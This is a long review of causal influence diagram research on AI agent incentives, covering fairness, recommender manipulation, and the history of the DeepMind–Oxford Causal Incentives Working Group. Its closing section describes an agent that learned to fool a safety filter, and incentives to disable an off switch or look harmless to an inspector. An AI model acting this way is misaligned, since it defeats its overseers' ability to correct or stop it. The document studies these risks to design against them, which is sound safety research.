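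Some optimal policy uses only requisite observations, and the rest of the theory depends on this fact. Any optimal policy does just as well if a non-requisite observation is replaced with a fixed value, for example by treating every applicant as a woman. Gender carries no information about accuracy given the prediction and the school, so the policy does as well as before.

Removing several observations at once can lose information even when each could safely be removed alone. If two thermometers always agree, someone who can read one doesn't need the other, but discarding both would lose the reading. The graphical test keeps both, because the true temperature has an arrow to each thermometer, so each remains d-connected to the temperature given the other. In general, if d-separation shows that an agent can ignore A given B and can ignore B given A, then the agent can ignore both. Statistical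 independence doesn't guarantee this. However, the graphical test sometimes keeps an observation that the agent could do without.

### Value of information

A diagram "admits" value of information for a variable if the variable has positive value of information in at least one SCIM with that graph. To test this for a variable that the agent neither observes nor affects, one adds an information link from the variable to the decision and checks whether the variable is then requisite. Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram admits value of information for the variable exactly when the variable passes this test.

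Soundness follows from the argument about ignoring gender. Completeness had been harder to prove. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen attempted a proof in 1999, but they inferred that any observation d-connected to utility has value. An observation can carry information about utility and still have no value, as with the lawn forecast that was right 75% of the time. Their criterion also conditioned on the wrong set of variables, so taken literally, it would have classified high school as useless to the grade predictor.

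Everitt and colleagues proved completeness by building, for every graph that passes the graphical test, a model in which the incentive is present. In the simplest case, the observation is a fair coin flip and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its decision matches the result. The agent averages 1 if it sees the flip and 0.5 if it doesn't.

The harder graphs connect the observation to the utility only through colliders, for example:

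W ← S₀ → C ← S₁ → utility

The agent observes W and C but not S₀ or S₁. Let S₀ and S₁ each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, let W copy S₀, and let C be the product S₀ × S₁. The agent chooses D from −1, 0 and 1, and its utility is D × S₁, so it wants to match S₁. If it chooses D = W × C, then

D = S₀ × S₀ × S₁ = S₁

and it always earns 1. If it cannot see W, then C reveals only whether the two hidden signs agree, and no policy averages better than 0. W works like the key to a cipher: useless alone, but necessary for reading C. On a longer path, the construction uses more random signs and more products. Everything off the path gets the value 0.

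### Response incentives

A policy responds to a variable X if setting X to some value x would change the decision in some case ε, that is, if D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε). X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision.

If there is no such path, the agent can use an optimal policy that relies only on requisite observations, and no change to X will affect its decision. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues reused the cipher, setting X to 1 and letting W be X × S₀. Forcing X to 0 then destroys the key, so the decision cannot match S₁ better than chance and must differ in some case from what it would have been without the intervention.

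An agent therefore needs both a way to respond and a reason to. Carey and colleagues had illustrated this with a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The number of graduate students has a response incentive because it affects attendance and the lecturer knows it. Student illness also affects attendance but has no response incentive, because the lecturer cannot know about it in advance. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper are known, but they have no response incentive either, because they have nothing to do with the test.

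In the grade example, race has a response incentive but no value of information. The predictor responds to race through the high school, and when the school is already an input, adding the applicant's race would not improve the prediction. If the university withholds the school from the predictor, race has no path to the decision, so the predictor cannot respond to it. But race then has value of information, because it is evidence about the school.

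A diagram that admits a response incentive may still describe a system that has none. Suppose there are two high schools, and the predictor scores 1 for correctly predicting whether a student will get good grades. If 90% of students from one school and 40% from the other get good grades, the best policy predicts success for the first school and failure for the second. It therefore responds to race whenever a student of a different race would have attended the other school. If the figures are 80% and 60%, the best policy predicts success for everyone, so its predictions don't respond to any variable.

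### When every optimal policy is unfair

Response incentives have a close connection to a definition of fairness that Matt Kusner and colleagues published in 2017. They called a decision counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute such as race if it would have been equally likely had the person's race been different, along with everything that race affects. Formally, for every decision d and every alternative attribute a′,

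P(D_a′ = d | pa, a) = P(D = d | pa, a)

where a is the person's actual attribute and pa stands for what the system actually observed about them.

Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Half of the proof is short, because without a response incentive some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes, and that policy is fair.

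The other half shows that there is no response incentive whenever a fair optimal policy exists. A fair policy might use a coin toss so that changing a particular applicant's race changes the decision but not the odds. The policy is then fair, yet it responds to race. But every decision that an optimal policy makes with positive probability must be equally good, so one can list the possible decisions in some order and always take the first that the policy might have chosen. The resulting policy is still optimal and no longer responds to race.

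Under Kusner and colleagues' graphical test, a decision can be unfair only if the sensitive attribute is an ancestor of it. In the grade diagram, both race and gender are ancestors of the predicted grade, so a predictor could treat applicants unfairly on either basis. Under the response incentive test, an accurate predictor has no need to discriminate by gender but may need to respond to race.

The paper's suggested remedy is to hide the high school from the predictor. That removes the incentive, but in this diagram it leaves gender as the only input, and gender does not help predict grades, so the most accurate policy would give every applicant the same prediction. A useful predictor would need other inputs, and these might correlate with race in ways the designers had not foreseen. Since race now has value of information, using such an input could make the predictor more accurate. It is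 also debatable whether the original predictor was objectionable, because race influenced it only through the quality of schooling. Everitt and colleagues left for future work definitions of fairness that distinguish between causal paths.

The theorem shows that when the incentive is absent, at least one optimal policy is fair. Training might find a different optimal policy, or one that is only close to optimal, so the theorem does not guarantee that the trained system will be fair.

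### Value of control

Value of control is the decision-analysis term for what earlier work called an intervention incentive. In a SCIM, the agent chooses a new function for the variable X instead of a new probability table. The test is still whether the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node.

The completeness proof has two cases. If the path avoids the decision, X is 0 and every later node on the path copies it, so setting X to 1 raises the utility by 1. If the path goes through the decision, the proof uses the cipher again with X set to 0, so the key is missing. An agent that can set X to 1 recovers the key.

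In the paper's diagram of a recommender, the system sees a model of the user's original opinions and picks posts. The posts and the original opinions determine the user's later opinions, which, together with the posts, determine clicks. Every node apart from the decision has a path to clicks, so each of them admits positive value of control. This includes the user's original opinions, which were fixed before the system chose anything.

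### Instrumental control incentives

To find out what an agent would use its decision to influence, Everitt and colleagues combined two hypothetical questions: what value X would take under another decision d, and what the utility would be if X took that value while the actual decision stayed in place. They wrote the answer as U with subscript X_d. X has an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy π*,

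E[U_{X_d} | pa, π*] ≠ E[U | pa, π*]

where pa is again what the agent observes. Carey and colleagues had stated in 2020 that the inequality need hold only for some alternative decision and some observation that occurs with positive probability.

Suppose the recommender earns 1 for each click, and users click at these rates:

| | Calm user | Agitated user | Chance of agitation | Average clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
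| Political posts | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Neutral posts | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.41 |

The averages come from weighting the first two columns by the chance of agitation. For political posts, the average is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62. The optimal policy is therefore to show political posts.

If users saw political posts but held the opinions they would have had after neutral ones, only 10% would be agitated, and the average would be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. This differs from 0.62, so opinion has an instrumental control incentive. The recommender chooses political posts only because they agitate users. Their average is 0.21 higher than that of neutral posts, with agitation adding 0.28 and the posts' direct effect being −0.07.

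Full control of opinion would be worth a little more to the system. It could then agitate everyone and earn 0.7, so the value of control is 0.08. The value is small because the system already has a lot of control.

The figure of 0.34 is calculated only from the probabilities of agitation and the click rates, so it does not depend on which division of users into groups is correct. Dawid's objection does not apply in this respect, but only because the theory assumes that the exogenous variables for opinion and clicks are independent. This assumption would be false if, for example, the people whom neutral posts agitate were also unusually fond of political posts. No experiment can fully check it, because nobody can show the same user both kinds of post in the same circumstances.

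A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility. When the path exists, one can build a model with a decision of 0 or 1 in which each node on the path copies the one before, so the utility equals the decision. The only optimal decision is then 1, and giving X the value it would have had under decision 0 reduces the utility to 0.

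These are the results of all four tests on the original grade diagram:

| | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grade | yes | no | yes | no |

Most of the entries for control are "yes" because the predictor would do better if it could make students' grades easier to predict. But it cannot, because its predictions do not affect the students. If the university used the predictions to decide who received extra teaching, the diagram would need an arrow from predicted grade to education, and education and grade would then both admit instrumental control incentives.

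### Removing the incentive from the recommender

Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. In the numerical example, posts are scored by how often a calm user clicks on them. Political posts then score 0.3 and neutral posts 0.4, so the optimal policy is to show neutral posts. This change removes the path from posts through opinion to reward. The recommender still has an incentive to control predicted clicks, which leads it to offer posts that people want.

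This works only if the predictions are about the original user. A model trained on ordinary browsing data might learn that users click more on political posts after seeing several of them, which would reintroduce the effect of agitation. The paper suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

In this example, the redesign reduces real clicks from 0.62 to 0.41. It also gives the system no reason to keep users calm. If calm users clicked on political posts at a rate of 0.45, the redesigned system would choose political posts and agitate 80% of its users as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues intended the definition to exclude such side effects. It identifies what an agent uses as a means to its utility, which matters if one fears that a more capable agent will look for better means, but it does not measure harm.

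### What the tests require

All four tests assume that the graph is correct. Suppose the decision determines X, and X determines the utility. A diagram with arrows from the decision to both X and the utility, but none from X to the utility, can still give the right probabilities under every policy. It even meets Heckerman and Shachter's condition for a causal influence diagram, but the test would find no incentive to control X. Everitt and colleagues considered the problem less serious than it sounds, because a system's designers choose its objective and inputs and so already know many of the arrows. However, designers are less likely to know how posts affect a user's opinions than what determines an accuracy score.

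The tests also cannot compare the strength of incentives. An opinion effect worth 0.28 clicks and one worth 0.0001 look the same in the graph, though a SCIM with realistic numbers would distinguish them. Causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a graph.

The definitions refer only to optimal policies, so the incentives they identify can change abruptly where behaviour would not. If political posts earned 0.42 and neutral posts 0.41, an imperfectly trained recommender might settle on either, but only choosing political posts would be optimal. Carey and colleagues had described incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict the behaviour of an agent that is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals.

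Finally, the theory covers only a single decision. This is enough for a classifier, or for a system that makes a series of unconnected choices. It can also represent a reinforcement learning agent if one treats the choice of its whole policy as one decision, but the diagram then doesn't show what the agent has reason to observe at each step.

### Several decisions

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extended the test for value of information to agents that make several decisions. Their result applies to soluble diagrams. In these, one can put the decisions in an order such that the agent can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done always satisfies this condition, and so do some forgetful ones.

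The test came from the statisticians Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen, who proved in 2000 that it is sound. One deletes a nonrequisite information link, rechecks the remaining links, and repeats this until every remaining link is requisite. Rechecking is necessary because deleting one link can make another useless. For example, an early observation may help only because it lets the agent arrange what it will see later, so if the agent can ignore the later observation, it can ignore the early one too. The order of deletion does not affect the result.

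Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that this test is also complete for chance variables. The coin-matching model is no longer enough for the proof, because an agent may see the coin before an early decision and again before a later one. If the agent earns 1 when the later decision matches the coin, it can ignore the coin the first time.

They solved this by adding another task that makes the early decision matter. The task amounts to a game with two drawers, each containing a random bit. The early decision opens one drawer. Before the later decision, the agent sees the coin, the open drawer and the bit inside it. The agent then names a drawer and states what that drawer contains. It earns one point if the statement is correct and another if it named the drawer the coin indicates.

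An agent that sees the coin before the early decision opens the indicated drawer and always scores 2. An agent that sees it only afterwards opens the wrong drawer half the time. When it does, it can still name the indicated drawer but has to guess the contents, so it averages 1.5 in those cases and 1.75 overall. Seeing the coin early is therefore worth 0.25.

With more decisions, each one along the way needs its own task to make it pass on the right information. Van Merwijk and colleagues arranged these tasks in a tree, with a branch for every information link that the tasks above it rely on. One variable may be needed in several tasks, so they first expanded the graph by copying nodes until the tasks no longer interfered. They proved that any information with value in the expanded graph also has value in the original. They then solved the model backwards from the last decision, showing at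 each step that the agent has to do what its task requires.

The theorem does not cover the value of remembering past decisions. Suppose the utility depends on two decisions, and the agent may or may not remember the first when making the second. The test keeps the link between them, but the agent could choose the best pair of decisions in advance and not need to remember the first.

The paper applies its test to an AI system that, at each step, receives a suggested action from a person who knows more about the reward, and then acts. The test confirms that each suggestion can have value for the system, which earlier researchers had argued informally. The same holds for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person's actions also affect the world directly. Van Merwijk and colleagues left it to future work to extend value of control, response incentives and instrumental control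 incentives.

### Parallel results from Columbia

After the 2019 preprint appeared, Elias Bareinboim of Columbia University and collaborators independently proved that the single-decision test for value of information is complete. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the result is in two papers from 2020, one on imitation learning by Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Bareinboim, and *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* by Lee and Bareinboim. Their version of the cipher used the same idea, with bits instead of signs.

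Lee and Bareinboim wanted to help agents learn efficiently by giving them fewer policies to search. They also let the agent choose which variables to control, whereas a causal influence diagram fixes the decisions in advance. They found that controlling every variable can be a mistake.

In one example, an agent can control two switches, X₁ and X₂. Two fair coins are hidden from the agent, but it can see a signal C that copies the first. If the agent leaves it alone, X₁ also copies the first coin, but with a 20% chance of error. X₂ copies the second coin, except that it takes the opposite value whenever X₁ and C disagree. The reward is 1 if C is 1 or X₂ matches the second coin, and 0 otherwise.

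- An agent that controls both switches has no way to know the second coin. It earns 1 whenever C is 1 and half the time otherwise, an average of 0.75.
- An agent that controls neither loses only when C is 0 and X₁ is in error, so it averages 0.9.
- An agent that sets X₁ equal to C and leaves X₂ alone always earns 1.

The second switch responds to information that the agent lacks, and that information is lost if the agent takes control of the switch. Of the 15 possible combinations of what to control and what to observe, all but two are either wasteful or always matched or beaten by another combination. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses an example with 15 policy spaces to argue that agents should intervene selectively.

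### When the agent forgets its own rules

Lee and Bareinboim's paper also gives a test for diagrams with several decisions, whether or not they are soluble. The test is sound and can rule out more than the earlier tests, including the need to remember some past decisions, but nobody knew whether it was complete. Sanghack Lee later joined the two lines of work by taking up this question with two researchers at Oxford. Their paper, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024), proved part of the answer.

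The question matters for control as well as information. An early action can help the agent gain utility through a later decision only if that decision uses what the action affected. Showing that an agent is not deliberately manipulating a variable may therefore require showing that a later observation is immaterial.

The simplest insoluble case in the paper is a relay. The agent sees a coin and makes a first decision. It then forgets the coin but sees its first decision, and makes a second decision that earns 1 if it matches the coin. The agent can always earn 1 by copying the coin and then copying its first decision. If it couldn't see its first decision, it would average 0.5. The diagram is insoluble because the agent can't interpret its first decision without knowing whether its earlier rule was to copy the coin or to reverse it. No existing test could determine whether a past decision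 might be worth observing in a graph like this.

In larger graphs, the cipher construction can fail because the agent may see both the key and the coded message at an earlier decision, work out the secret and pass it on. It then no longer needs the key at the later decision. Carey and colleagues prevented this by using two secret bits and giving the earlier decision only two possible values, which can carry only one bit. The key then determines which of the two bits the agent can learn and must report at the later decision.

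They used this method to prove that one of the conditions in Lee and Bareinboim's test is necessary. If no observation in a graph satisfies that condition, and the graph passes the basic single-decision tests, then every observation is material in some model. They could not prove that the remaining conditions are necessary. They also found graphs for which it is hard to build a model in which the observation matters, and these graphs may eventually show that the test is incomplete.

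## The working group: people, money and places of publication, 2020 to 2024

The first papers on incentives came from DeepMind, but much of the theory that replaced them had Oxford researchers among its lead authors. Researchers from DeepMind and Oxford worked together through the Causal Incentives Working Group, which Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded in late 2020.

### Founders and first members

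Everitt was at DeepMind, and Carey was at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity. According to the institute, the group's other first members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto. Carey's CV dates the group from 2021, but the collaboration began earlier. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls talking with Everitt at the institute in 2019 about Pearl's causal models, which seemed as if they might be relevant to AI safety.

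Carey trained in medicine and bioinformatics, then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with AI risk, and interned at OpenAI. Carey joined the Oxford institute in November 2018 and led its AI safety team from 2019. That year Carey also spoke about incentives at DeepMind's safety seminar and at a DeepMind workshop in Iceland. This contact led to the January 2020 paper that corrected DeepMind's original incentive definitions. Later in 2020, Carey began a doctorate in statistics at Oxford under Robin Evans.

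In its announcement, the institute credited the new group with four papers, but two of them, *Agent Incentives* and the paper on reward tampering, were revisions of older work. So at first the group was mostly a new name for an existing collaboration.

It grew over the next few years. The slides for Carey and colleagues' tutorial in July 2023 list 13 members:

- five at Oxford: Carey, James Fox, Lewis Hammond, David Hyland and Shreshth Malik
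- two at Imperial College London: Francis Rhys Ward and Matt MacDermott
- two at Google DeepMind, as the company was by then called: Everitt and Jonathan Richens
- one each at King's College London (Milad Kazemi), University College London (Reuben Adams), New York University (Sebastian Benthall) and the University of Barcelona (Damiano Fornasiere)

Ten months later, the slides for *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) again listed 13 people, with a fourteenth place marked by a question mark and the word "You". Malik and Adams had left, and Alvin Ånestrand of Chalmers and Cristina Garbacea of Chicago had joined.

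### Meetings, software and theses

That invitation seems to have been sincere. On its website, the group asks anyone working on a related topic to write to Everitt if they want to come to meetings. Membership was loose enough that several regular co-authors, such as Zachary Kenton and Sebastian Farquhar, are on neither list of members.

The members also shared tools. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a 2021 report by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, describes PyCID, a Python library. A user writes down a diagram and its probabilities, and the library finds the optimal policies and applies the graphical criteria for incentives. It also computes equilibria for games and generates random diagrams, which helps users look for counterexamples before trying to prove a theorem. The tutorials run in a web browser with nothing to install. The group also released a package for drawing the diagrams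 in LaTeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use.

Much of the research also counted towards doctorates. Carey's thesis consists largely of three papers: an extended version of *Agent Incentives*, a paper with Everitt on shutting AI systems down safely, and the paper on insoluble diagrams with Lee and Evans. Fox also wrote an Oxford thesis on the group's subject matter, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (2024), with Alessandro Abate as one of the supervisors. Abate and Michael Wooldridge, both Oxford computer scientists, co-wrote all the group's papers on games.

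### Who led the papers

The publication list of the Causal Incentives Working Group has 20 papers from 2019 to 2024. Three came out before the group existed, and the table shows the other 17. The list doesn't give institutions, so those in the table come from the papers, DeepMind and the group's slides. For three papers from 2022, these sources don't establish where the first author was working at the time.

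Most of the venues are conferences. AAAI covers all of AI, while NeurIPS and ICLR are among the largest meetings on machine learning. AAMAS is about autonomous agents, UAI about reasoning under uncertainty, and TARK about the theory of rationality and knowledge. SciPy is for people who write scientific software in Python. *Synthese* and *Artificial Intelligence* are journals.

| Year | Paper | First author's institution | DeepMind authors include | Venue |
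|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Agent Incentives* | DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto (three equal authors) | Everitt, Ortega, Legg | AAAI |
| 2021 | *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* | Toronto and DeepMind | Everitt | AAAI |
| 2021 | *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* | Oxford | Everitt | AAMAS |
| 2021 | *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* | DeepMind | Everitt, Kumar, Krakovna | *Synthese* |
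| 2021 | *PyCID* | Oxford | Everitt | SciPy |
| 2022 | *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* | uncertain | Everitt | AAAI |
| 2022 | *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information* | Oxford (Carey, joint first author) | Everitt | AAAI |
| 2022 | *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* | uncertain | Everitt, Chiappa | AAAI |
| 2022 | *Counterfactual Harm* | uncertain | uncertain | NeurIPS |
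| 2023 | *Discovering Agents* | DeepMind | Kenton, Kumar, Everitt | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2023 | *Reasoning about Causality in Games* | Oxford | Everitt | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2023 | *Human Control* | Oxford | Everitt | UAI |
| 2023 | *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* | Oxford | none | TARK |
| 2023 | *Honesty Is the Best Policy* | Imperial | Everitt | NeurIPS |
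| 2023 | *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* | Imperial | Everitt | preprint |
| 2024 | *The Reasons that Agents Act* | Imperial | Everitt | AAMAS |
| 2024 | *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* | DeepMind | Richens, Everitt | ICLR |

Academics led nine of the 17 papers, and DeepMind researchers led three. Two more fit both groups, because *Agent Incentives* had three equal first authors and Eric Langlois, who led the paper on modified actions, listed both DeepMind and Toronto as affiliations. The remaining three are the uncertain cases. Counting all five as DeepMind's would still leave academics ahead, nine to eight.

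Counting first authors understates DeepMind's part, though, or at least Everitt's. Everitt is an author of 15 of the 17 papers, including eight of the nine that academics led. He is the only DeepMind author on most of those eight. Carey, the other founder, is an author of seven. DeepMind therefore contributed to the university-led work mainly through Everitt's time.

Oxford led the papers on games, the software and the paper on human control, while Imperial led the papers on deception, intention and decision theory. DeepMind led the work on reward tampering, on how to discover agents, and on why robust agents need a causal model of the world. DeepMind itself announced the agent-discovery work in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022).

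The split is least convincing for human control and agent discovery. *Human Control* has two authors, Carey and Everitt, one from each side, and Carey was an intern at DeepMind from July to October 2022, the year before the paper appeared. *Discovering Agents* includes MacDermott of Imperial among its authors. Each of DeepMind's two later subjects also has only one paper up to 2024.

The papers on games had mostly Oxford authors. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, Hammond and colleagues) had five authors, four of them at Oxford, and *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) had six, five of them at Oxford. By 2024 this work could continue without DeepMind. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, all at Oxford, wrote *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), which is not on the group's list.

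Nothing suggests that anyone planned this division. It may reflect who was available to supervise, since a student of Abate's would naturally write about games.

### From workshops to journals

The early results appeared as preprints and at workshops. DeepMind's comparison of safety proposals was presented in 2019 at an AI safety workshop at IJCAI, a general AI conference. Carey and Langlois's paper on incentives was presented at a safety workshop at AAAI. Most people who attend safety workshops already care about the subject.

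After the group formed, it shifted to publishing at the main conferences. Five of its nine papers from 2021 and 2022 appeared at AAAI. The eight from 2023 and 2024 were spread more widely, with no more than two in any one venue, though AAAI reprinted the abstracts of both articles from *Artificial Intelligence*, one on discovering agents and one by Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) on games.

Two of the papers won awards, though neither was a collaboration between DeepMind and academics. *On Imperfect Recall*, written entirely by academics, was the best paper at TARK in 2023. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, written by two DeepMind researchers, received an honourable mention for outstanding paper at ICLR in 2024.

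Only three of the 17 papers appeared at NeurIPS or ICLR, where researchers publish much of the work on training neural networks. Most of the others appeared in venues for readers interested in formal models of agents, games and uncertainty. This was sensible for papers whose main results are theorems, because these readers can judge whether a completeness proof is interesting and correct. But few of them train large models, so publishing there did little by itself to bring the ideas to people who do.

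The group wrote separately for safety researchers. Everitt and Carey's progress report appeared on DeepMind's safety research blog and on a forum about AI risk. In 2023 Everitt, Hammond and colleagues began a series of forum posts, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, which they tried to keep free of jargon. Eight members signed the first post on the group's behalf, and only Everitt was from DeepMind. They hoped the research would help designers of AI systems and regulators, who need to know what counts as sufficient evidence of safety.

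The work seems to have had an audience inside the company too. Several slides from the 2023 tutorial, which was open to anyone at the UAI conference, carry a footer that restricts them to DeepMind employees, most likely because someone first made them for an internal talk.

The move into journals began to lead to machine learning publications only later. ML Anthology, an index of papers in the field, lists two by Richens and Everitt at the 2025 meeting of ICML, another of the largest machine learning conferences. David Abel was a third author on one, and Alexis Bellot was lead author on the other. None of the Oxford or Imperial members co-wrote either paper.

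### Money and size

DeepMind employed Everitt, Richens and Kenton, and in 2022 Everitt was leading a "small team" there on causal approaches to the safety of artificial general intelligence. The students had other sources of funding. In his thesis, Carey thanks Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that was a major funder of AI safety research, for making the doctorate possible.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge two funders in *Agent Incentives*. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, contributed through a grant to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The grant probably supported Carey's share of the work, because the centre has a page on Carey as a co-founder of the working group. The other funder was the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada. Its award was probably a doctoral scholarship for Langlois, because the reference number has the council's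 code for one and Langlois was the only author at a Canadian university.

In a 2023 survey of safety research, an outside editor who signs as Gavin estimated the group's size at the equivalent of four to eight full-time researchers and described its resources as a "small fraction of Deepmind". If that is right, and the 13 people on the group's slides did most of the work, each gave it about a third to two thirds of their time on average. By comparison, the survey's guess for the most ambitious kind of interpretability, which tries to reconstruct the algorithms inside a neural network, was about 80 people.

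A successor, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), widened the range to one to ten. It lists DeepMind, EA Funds and the grant platform Manifund as funders, but gives the amount only as "Some tacitly from DM". These figures are rough, since each entry in the second survey took about an hour to compile and the first carries a warning to expect more than ten mistakes.

The only grant with a published amount is the $60,300 that Fornasiere and a collaborator, Pietro Greiner, received through Manifund to work on formal definitions of disempowerment, meaning the loss of people's ability to shape their own lives. Gavin lists this as a separate project, although Fornasiere was a member of the group. The grant may be why the 2024 survey includes Manifund among the group's funders.

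### The end of the Oxford institute

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, which probably affected the group less than it would have three years earlier. Carey had left the institute's staff in July 2022 to continue as a doctoral student, and the other Oxford members whose departments are on record were in computer science. Graduation was a more immediate threat, because the group was made up largely of students and had to keep finding new ones. Fox and Carey both submitted their theses in the first half of 2024.

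Some of the founding work was still unfinished. Carey's thesis lists the extended version of *Agent Incentives*, written with Langlois, Chris van Merwijk, Legg and Everitt, as under review. Carey and colleagues last revised the preprint in June 2025, more than five years after first releasing it.

Members' careers are easier to follow at DeepMind than elsewhere. An undated profile lists Richens as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's alignment team, and the 2025 papers show that Richens and Everitt were still working together. In June 2024 Fox was dividing time between Oxford and the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre that hosts safety researchers. There is much less public information about where the former students work in 2026.

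### What each side gained, and at what price

The arrangement gave DeepMind people who could spend months on a single proof, and expertise that a small safety team would not usually have, such as Wooldridge's in game theory and Evans's in statistics. It also produced much of the work DeepMind had planned for Part II of its first paper. Carey and van Merwijk led the work on problems with several decisions, and Hammond and Fox led the work on those with several agents.

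The students gained open problems to work on and an experienced co-author at a leading AI company, where Carey also interned. In the thesis, Carey writes of being "very proud of how far this research direction has come" and glad to have shared the journey with Everitt.

Members acknowledged early on that they had spent little time directly on safety problems, partly because projects had to fit within people's doctorates. Doctorates favor results that one person can finish and defend, such as a complete graphical criterion. Studying whether a real recommender manipulates its users may not produce one. Carey describes his thesis as "conceptual and theoretical", and it includes no experiments on AI systems. The group did run some, mostly to illustrate a definition or check a prediction.

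Academic publishing was also slow. *Artificial Intelligence* received the paper on causality in games in March 2022 and accepted it in April 2023. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most safety researchers became interested in understanding different systems.

The biggest drawback may have been the dependence on Everitt, who was the contact for new members and the link to DeepMind on nearly every joint paper. If he had changed jobs or research topics, most of the academics would have lost their only regular co-author at the company.

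The public record does not show what terms, if any, DeepMind and the universities agreed on, how much the company spent, or whether it reviewed the academics' papers before publication or let them use its models and computers. Author lists do not show who first had an idea. The count of nine papers to three is good evidence of who did most of the writing and proving, but DeepMind may have had more influence over which questions the group asked.

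## Interruption, fairness and manipulation, 2021 to 2022

Three of the group's papers applied its theory of incentives to practical questions: how agents learn when people override their actions, how accurate predictors become unfair, and how to train a recommender that has no incentive to manipulate its users.

### When a supervisor overrides the agent

A supervisor may need to override a learning agent, for example to keep a self-driving car on the road. The agent then learns partly from actions it did not choose, and may come to rely on the supervisor or learn to get around them. In an earlier experiment, William Saunders and colleagues trained a filter to block an agent's dangerous actions, but the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) set out to predict which learning algorithms lead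 to such behaviour.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s, and the agent then carries out that action. Langlois and Everitt added a function

P_A(a | π, s)

for the probability that the agent ends up carrying out action a in state s when its policy is π. They called the result a modified-action Markov decision process. If P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s), nobody is interfering and the process is an ordinary one. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can describe a supervisor who first tests the agent in a simulation or inspects its neural network. It can also describe faulty motors, or damage that the agent has done to itself.

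An agent might respond to overrides in two harmful ways. It might steer towards states where the supervisor has less power, for example by disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. It might also shape its policy to avoid triggering the override, for example by looking harmless to an inspector, which is an adversarial policy incentive.

### What each algorithm assumes

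Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards

reward received + γ × Q(next state, next action)

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Three of the four algorithms that Langlois and Everitt analysed use this formula, but they fill in the next action differently:

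- Q-learning uses whichever action has the highest estimate, even if the supervisor would block it.
- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's own policy, as if nobody will interfere.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent really carries out next, after any override.

The fourth approach, black-box optimization, uses no such estimates. It tries whole policies, records how much reward each earns, and keeps adjusting them towards the better ones.

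The formulas for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa don't include the function P_A. If the supervisor replaces one action with another, the algorithm attributes the result to the replacement, so the blocked action keeps its high estimate. Langlois and Everitt proved that both algorithms converge to the values that would be correct if nobody interfered. The proof requires the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. That may not happen under supervision, because a supervisor who always blocks an action also prevents the agent from learning what it leads to.

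A causal influence diagram shows how these algorithms differ. Black-box optimization solves the real problem, in which arrows run from P_A to the agent's actions and from there to its rewards. The best policy depends on the override, and the diagram admits both adversarial incentives. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa in effect solve a problem without the arrows from P_A to the actions, so they have no incentive to respond to the override. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but chooses its current action as if that action will not be overridden. It therefore has an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive.

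This result qualifies the programme's original claim that one can work out incentives from the objective and the environment, whatever the system's inner workings. All four algorithms have the same rewards and environment here, yet their incentives differ, so the diagram has to represent the problem that each algorithm effectively solves.

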